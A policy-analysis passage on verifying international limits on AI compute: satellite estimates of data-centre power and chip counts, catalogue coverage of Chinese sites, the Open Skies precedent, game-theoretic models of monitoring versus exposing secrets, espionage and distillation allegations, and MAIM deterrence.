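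5. They divide this capacity by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power, which is what the servers and network equipment can draw.
6. They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If the chip type is unknown, they infer it from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened.
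7. They multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and express the total in H100-equivalents.

Colossus 2, the data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI began in 2025, shows how well this can work. An image from September 8, 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Suppose an analyst knew only this and that xAI was installing Nvidia's GB200 servers. Each chip in them draws up to 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the equipment raises this to about 2.09 kilowatts:

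200,000 kW / 2.09 kW ≈ 96,000 chips.

Each chip has the computing capacity of about 2.53 H100s, so the site would have about 242,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That margin gives a range of 143 to 280 megawatts for power and 173,000 to 339,000 H100-equivalents for computing capacity.

The company's filing for a stock-market listing later put the first cluster at about 110,000 processors, or 278,000 H100-equivalents, so the estimate from the chillers was about 13 percent too low. *xAI's Colossus 2*, a commercial analysis by Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), had counted 119 chillers two weeks before the September image and also estimated about 200 megawatts.

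The same method can test companies' public claims. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world to exceed the 1*. Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's IT power at 239 megawatts in January and 490 megawatts in April.

Estimates for other sites may be less accurate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, but the analysts had tuned the model on the same data. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

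Even the usual error would matter for a treaty. If an agreement capped a site at 200 megawatts, analysts would need an estimate of about 280 megawatts to be 90 percent sure the site was over the cap, assuming they overestimate as often as they underestimate.

### Coverage and the gap in China

In November 2025 the catalogue covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. *How to Catch a GPU* still uses that figure. Coverage reached 44 percent by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46 percent by December 3, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. In late November the catalogue held 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

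These percentages don't measure the chance of finding a hidden site, because most owners in the catalogue were not hiding their sites. They are also a poor guide to coverage of China, because most of the sites are American and Epoch AI publishes no separate figure for Chinese coverage. China had about 9 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, so a catalogue could cover 46 percent of the total without including any Chinese sites.

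The best-documented Chinese case is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye (2026) examined in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone's buildings have few or no cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't house powerful AI chips. Such evidence could help an intelligence service avoid some false alarms about ordinary data centres.

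Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Three seemed to be running, because some of their fans had left coloured ghosts in the images, as moving fans do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the IT power of these three at 170 megawatts, after reducing the figure because only about 76 percent of the area's server racks are reportedly in use. The final estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

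That interval depends on the chips being Huawei's own, which Cottier and Bye inferred from documents and sales estimates. Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia chips, gets more than twice as much computing capacity from each megawatt. The roofs would look the same if the three buildings held smuggled Nvidia chips of that kind, but 170 megawatts would then support about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

Elsewhere in China the evidence is thinner. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger site whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tour of a campus in the same city that is cooled without central chillers, so a method that relies on counting chillers might not work there. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-centre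 capacity differ by a factor of 15.

### Checking companies against photographs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) examines what images add to companies' announcements. It tracks construction at one site and identifies the equipment at another.

The first is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a satellite image from the day before showed disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed workers still laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures". It also moved its completion date from 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

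At the second site, Colossus 1, also in Memphis, the dispute was over gas turbines. xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. In July it got approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

This is a small example of public monitoring of a numerical limit. Residents, regulators and the company could all count the same turbines, and nobody had to protect a source. But local authorities could enforce the limit, turbines stand outdoors, and the people taking aerial photographs knew where to look.

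The Federation's analyst doubts that images alone can reliably find even very large data centres without knowing where to look, because the buildings can look too generic. Images are also better for following construction than for judging what happens afterwards. Until the roof covers the floor, they may even show where the rows of server racks will go.

### Why a published image differs from a leaked secret

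A commercial image reveals nothing about American spy satellites, unlike the photograph President Trump posted in 2019. Washington can cite a commercial image in a complaint, and Beijing can buy the original or ask another company to photograph the building again.

Each government also knows that the other can do this. An image unnoticed in a company's archive does not help, because neither government can be sure the other has seen it. Once Washington cites the image in a complaint, both governments have the same evidence and each knows the other has it, which is more than almost-public monitoring offers.

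Shared evidence can also deter racing with a lower chance of detection than secret evidence requires. The two-mode agreement, which relies on secret evidence, needed about a 42 percent chance of detecting racing. If both governments see every report and follow grim trigger, about 16 percent is enough. Open sources would then need to expose only about one hidden program in six, although any false alarm would still end the agreement for good.

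Sharing commercial images can still put sources at risk. A picture of a hidden site, like a request for an inspection, may lead Beijing to ask why anyone was looking there. Beijing would have no reason to ask this about a site that researchers have already catalogued.

The Pentagon's space report of October 2026 included the clearest picture yet of China's secretive spaceplane, taken by the American company Vantor in May 2024, according to *China's spacecraft photographed in new intel report* (Novelly, 2026). Because the picture was commercial, the Pentagon could show a satellite docked to the vehicle without revealing what its own sensors can see. But the scene lasted only a short time, so nobody can photograph it again to check, as they could with a building. The picture also doesn't establish the report's wider claims about Chinese weapons, such as its forecast for advanced lasers, which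 one outside expert called speculative.

### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, which NATO members and former Warsaw Pact states signed in 1992, set up a system for producing shared images. Each member accepted a quota of unarmed observation flights over its whole territory. The treaty took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. Officers from the observed country inspected the aircraft and joined the flights. The cameras could show details down to about 30 centimetres, roughly the resolution that analysts now need to count the fans on a chiller.

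The observed country received a copy of the images, and any other member could buy one. Small countries without satellites could therefore judge an accusation for themselves.

Disputes over access contributed to the American and Russian withdrawals from the Open Skies Treaty. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad and kept aircraft away from part of its border with Georgia. The United States cited these restrictions when it left in November 2020. American critics had also argued that satellites made the flights unnecessary and that Russia was using its own flights to study American infrastructure. Russia then wanted the remaining members to promise not to pass images to the United States, and it left in December 2021 after failing to get the assurances it sought.

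The Open Skies rule on sharing images worked while both the United States and Russia were members. After the United States left, Russia feared that American allies would still pass the images to Washington. Commercial images avoid this problem because anyone can buy them, at least in principle. But they carry no right of access, and China never belonged to Open Skies, so it is not used to agreeing to foreign observation from above.

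### When images are missing or wrong

American satellite companies need a government licence, and Washington can restrict what they collect or sell on national security grounds. For more than two decades, American rules kept the companies from selling sharp images of Israel. In 2001 the Pentagon instead bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan during the war there. In March 2025 the United States briefly cut off Ukraine's access to a government service that supplied commercial images.

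A crisis over an AI agreement would give governments a strong reason to do this again, just when outsiders most needed to see the evidence. The 1972 promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites would not cover it, because a government that tells its own companies to stop selling images isn't interfering with anyone's satellite. An AI agreement could include a promise to keep images of data centres on sale. Buying from companies in several countries would also help.

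A government could fake an image or give it a false date. In 2014 Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers on the day Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down. The investigative group Bellingcat obtained commercial images of the area and concluded that the dates were false. Independent images make forgery less dangerous. A data centre is also easier to check than a mobile launcher because it stays in one place.

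Honest analysts can also count the same chillers correctly and then make the same wrong assumption when converting the count into an estimate. The Federation's analyst had worked on Epoch AI's catalogue, so the agreement between the Federation and Epoch AI about Colossus 1 is not independent confirmation. If both governments relied on one catalogue, an error in it would mislead both. They would at least be arguing about the same estimate, and the accused government could publish a permit or open the building to show where the estimate went wrong.

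Concealment is a harder problem, because a government that wants to hide a site can read Epoch AI's published method. Counting fans already fails for some ordinary buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power. It also warns that sites below 100 megawatts, which attract less attention, could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity. A catalogue of the largest sites would be little help to governments looking for much smaller clusters, near the detection limits described earlier.

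Commercial images, like all overhead images, also don't show what the chips are doing. They may not even show when a data center changes users. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Satellite images taken before and after that change could have shown the same roofs and chillers.

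## Espionage on AI developers: monitoring and hostile act at once

The outside of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing, so a government checking a limit on training would want to see inside. An American intruder in a Chinese developer's network could read the logs of its training runs, which record how many chips ran and for how long. The same intruder might also copy the finished model, because its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are files on connected machines. The intruder could also learn the developer's methods and find out which cooling pump or software update to tamper with to stop a run.

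Invited inspectors would raise a similar problem. Daley points out that checking a declared training run might require information on the site's chip inventory, wiring, workload and network traffic. A rival could use this to work out how quickly the host can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

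Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom save the money spent on an arms race by agreeing to the outcome it would have produced. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, since a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect everything. Coe and Vaynman argue that such inspections would also reveal information the other side could exploit. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

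In the model, one state monitors and the other may secretly arm. In an AI version, Washington monitors and Beijing decides whether to race. The two divide a benefit worth 1 per period. Racing reduces Beijing's payoff by *k* per period and succeeds with probability λ, after which Beijing can demand a larger share. With probability τ, Washington detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If the deal breaks down, the two states fight or race openly, which wastes part of the benefit.

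Beijing complies only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The right-hand side is Beijing's expected gain from racing. W is what it gets once it is ahead, and V is what it gets if Washington catches it. S, on the left-hand side, is the most Washington can offer for compliance. Beijing loses S if Washington detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, since success is obvious to everyone.

When monitoring reveals other secrets, a deal must meet a second condition. It must give Washington at least what it could get by exploiting those secrets, and Beijing at least what it could get by expelling the monitors and racing. No deal is possible if the two amounts add up to more than there is to divide.

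For a numerical example, let the discount factor be 0.9, so that the whole benefit is worth 10. An open race leaves each state with 4.5. Beijing gets 8.5 if it pulls ahead in secret, and each attempt costs 0.3 and succeeds 20 percent of the time. The first condition becomes

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.3,

so Washington must detect at least 33 percent of attempts. Suppose that American intelligence detects only 20 percent on its own, and Beijing has to admit monitors to make up the difference.

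Beijing's option of expelling the monitors and racing is worth (0.9 × [0.2 × 8.5 + 0.8 × 4.5] − 0.3) / 0.9 ≈ 4.97. The deal must give Beijing at least that much, which leaves at most 5.03 for Washington. If the monitors' discoveries would make an open race worth more than 5.03 to Washington, it will break the deal. The table assumes that Beijing loses whatever Washington gains this way.

| Washington's gain from each extra ten points of detection | Detection needed to deter Beijing | Most detection that is safe for Beijing |
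|---|---|---|
| **None** | 33% | 100% |
| **0.10** | 38% | 73% |
| **0.25** | 56% | 41% |

The middle column rises because Washington has less to offer Beijing for complying when Washington has a better alternative. In the last row, no level of access works, although both states would gain from a deal. In the first row, access has no drawback. Coe and Vaynman prove that in this case a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and that monitoring never has to be perfect. In an appendix, they find similar results when both states can arm.

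Agreements are easier to sustain in the model than they would be under private monitoring, because both states see the same signal and it never raises a false alarm. The model also assumes that the trade-off arises from access the monitored state has granted. With AI, an agency that breaks into a developer's network gains the same dangerous knowledge without permission, and Beijing can't choose how much a successful hacker sees, even though it could refuse inspectors.

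### Iraq and the INF Treaty

Coe and Vaynman's most troubling case is Iraq between 1991 and 2003. The Iraqi office that concealed weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to Saddam's palaces and to that office, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, but it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, so some of the suspicion was justified. A Chinese laboratory that turned inspectors away to protect its methods would look much like one hiding a forbidden training run.

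The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, American officials proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, then realized they could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories. They later proposed access to a single missile plant, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides now thought the risk was small, and they signed the treaty.

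How well this would work for AI depends partly on how easily an observer can tell forbidden from permitted activity. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine this question in *Dual Use Deception* for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Daley takes two extremes from their work, a missile silo, which looks like nothing else, and a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is as conspicuous as the silo, but its uses are as hard to tell apart as the fermenter's. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI generally is unlikely to succeed, but that an agreement confined to superintelligence could survive a less than ideal trade-off.

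### Proved thefts and alleged ones

The clearest proven case of AI espionage involves an insider. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken over 2,000 pages of Google's internal AI documents while quietly setting up his own company in China, according to Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee. Under American law, economic espionage means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government, whether or not that government ordered the theft.

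Former officials told the same committee on July 21, 2026 that there is much more to worry about. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the campaign against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Both were giving expert opinion about a likely threat, and none of the testimony reported in Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) identified a spy inside an AI laboratory.

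Most of the public accusations concern distillation, which requires no break-in. According to Fox News, Anthropic alleged early in 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

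On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleged that Moonshot AI alone had distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and used resellers that stripped out identifying data. When a developer blocked one route, the traffic automatically switched to another.

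The agencies acknowledged that distillation is often legitimate. Just Security considers it illegitimate when it involves fraudulent accounts and deliberate evasion of a developer's defences. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* observes that they allege Beijing knew of the campaigns, not that it directed them.

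China rejected all of this. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The ministry objected to double standards but did not accuse the American companies of theft, since the Chinese models in question are open for anyone to use.

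The table separates how well each claim is established from how much the access would help a government check a limit on computing power.

| Claim | Status | Use for checking a computing limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A Google engineer stole AI files** | Proved in court | Some, if the files show how the company runs its clusters |
| **Six Chinese firms distilled American models** | Alleged by three US agencies, denied by Beijing | Very little |
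| **American firms distilled Chinese models** | Asserted by Beijing, which named no firms | Very little |
| **Chinese spies work inside American AI laboratories** | Expert warning without a named case | Potentially a great deal |

Distillation is a poor way to monitor a limit because a model's answers show what it can do, not how much computing power went into it. The public record is therefore mainly about copying. It also comes mostly from one side, since neither government publishes its own operations. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 gave a hint of how well American intelligence sees into Chinese laboratories. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, according to the 2025 AI Frontiers essay on the observability problem.

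### Spying as a basis for deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that spying on AI developers could keep the peace. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with missiles. If each side knows this and can see the other's progress, neither has much to gain from suddenly trying to get there first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors.

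In his AI Frontiers essay, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can monitor their rivals' AI progress well enough. Chips and data centres are imperfect proxies for progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much, as R1 suggested. A breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. Many laboratories at many sites are hard to watch, particularly in China, where leading firms have close ties to the state and counterintelligence faces few legal limits. Spying may also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent, because information about a rival's progress can help a state overtake that rival.

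Arnold gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. If American analysts mistook this for a bid for superintelligence, Washington might sabotage an innocent project. The high stakes make such a mistake more likely. If missing a real bid would be 20 times as bad as attacking an innocent project, Washington should attack whenever the chance of a real bid is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. In the earlier example with 500 innocent sites, alarms from two sources were true 6 percent of the time. Washington would act on all of them, and about 94 percent of its targets would be innocent. This is the opposite of the problem with grim trigger, where a patient government ignored alarms because it had so much to lose by acting on them.

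Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI programs and prepare cyberattacks, since that is their job. MAIM would add discussions of red lines, agreed steps of escalation and, eventually, verification. They also say that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had earlier objected that victims might not be able to tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out.

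Their reply is persuasive when the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but it does not solve Arnold's problem. A state must still decide whether to attack based on evidence its rival has not seen, and it needs the rival's cooperation to improve that evidence.

The most systematic assessment comes from Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that takes the reply into account. For simplicity it assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. It splits the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability:

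- China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70 percent).
- If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how many conditions must be met. Delaney thinks Chinese espionage would probably reveal what American laboratories were doing. Beijing would find it harder to predict what an unprecedented technology would lead to, and stolen files could not tell it that. Even if deterrence worked at first, Delaney expects it to last only if states can verify that nobody is making a secret attempt.

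### Daley's feedback loop

Daley describes how the trade-off could get worse over time. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive access. That access increases the fear of spying.

Better monitoring technology may not make a deal easier to reach, because AI systems that can spot a forbidden training run can also infer other things from harmless-looking compliance data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The rival can store the data and reanalyse it later with more capable systems, so the host has to consider what it might reveal in five years. In the numerical example, such systems could raise Washington's gain from each ten points of detection from 0.10 to 0.25, which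 would make a possible deal impossible even though monitoring had improved.

No AI agreement has existed long enough to test this account. Iraq partly fits it, since American demands and Iraqi resistance intensified each other for years. The INF negotiations are a counterexample, because the negotiators redesigned the inspections instead of demanding more of them.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, would require the agreement to specify what each monitoring channel can reveal beyond compliance. Testers would check what leaks when a rival makes repeated queries or combines the answers with other data, and the inspected state could verify what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Daley also wants trusted panels to test claims about possible evasion before negotiators rely on them, so that opponents can't treat every imaginable trick as proof that the agreement is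 unverifiable. He expects these measures only to slow the loop. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works against a hostile state. Filters on an official channel also can't limit what a state learns by spying.

### Whether better security would blind a monitor

Feith recommends that American laboratories restrict access to their most sensitive systems, watch employees for unusual behaviour and work with the government on vetting. If Chinese laboratories did the same, American intelligence would lose some of its best chances to learn what those laboratories' chips were computing.

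How much this matters depends on what other evidence is available. Suppose satellites and trade records give Washington a 30 percent chance per period of detecting a hidden program, and agents and hacked networks independently give it a 40 percent chance. Together they give it a 58 percent chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58). That is above the 42 percent or so that the two-mode agreement needs, but if better security shuts out the agents and hackers, the chance falls to 30 percent and the agreement fails.

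Delaney accepts that anyone who prefers deterrence by sabotage to an American dash for superintelligence should not want laboratories to reach security level 5, the highest level on a scale devised by the research organization RAND and one meant to stop even the most capable state hackers. Weaker security lets rivals see more and makes their cyberattacks more likely to succeed, so they have less need of missiles. Delaney adds that even theft could be stabilizing, because a state able to steal its rival's models may never fall far behind and so has less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of either disrupting or stealing the leading models.

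Criminals and other states could exploit the same security weaknesses that let a rival government monitor a laboratory for reassurance. Theft would also undermine a limit on training, because a state that steals a model gets its capabilities without doing its own training run.

At declared sites, the two governments could avoid this choice by closing the covert routes and opening an official one, such as tamper-evident records of chip use that a joint body checks. They would have to build the official route first, or neither could see much for a time. Undeclared sites have no official route, and a government hiding a forbidden run would secure it as well as it could regardless of the agreement. Ordinary improvements in laboratory security would therefore make little difference there, though better vetting might stop a foreign service from recruiting someone who knew about the site.

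### Whether the victim can tell monitoring from theft

Suppose a network administrator in Hangzhou finds that somebody has used a stolen password to read files on a training cluster. A spy checking compliance, a thief and a saboteur would all begin by getting a password and mapping the network. The administrator would have to infer the intruder's purpose from what they did next.

The amount of data taken can help a developer distinguish monitoring from theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, whereas a summary of its training run might fit into a few megabytes. A developer that sees a terabyte leaving its network can be fairly sure that this is not a compliance check. But methods are as compact as logs. Ding's 2,000 pages would fit on a memory stick, and an intruder who copied a similar number of pages might have taken a training recipe, evidence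 of a breach or both. Sabotage is even harder to rule out, because an intruder can read logs for a year and then use the same access to destroy the cluster.

The intruder's government could say that it was only checking compliance, but a government that was stealing secrets would say the same. Under MAIM, even a true claim would not reassure the victim, because the proposal relies on states being able both to watch a rival's project and to disable it. A careful victim would therefore shut the intruder out whatever its purpose. This would not break any settled rule, because the promises that protect satellites don't clearly cover this kind of access.

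If the intruder had been checking compliance, its government could no longer monitor the site and might wonder what the administrator was trying to hide. The victim would have learned that its rival was inside its network and might plan an intrusion of its own. All of this could happen while both governments were complying with the agreement.
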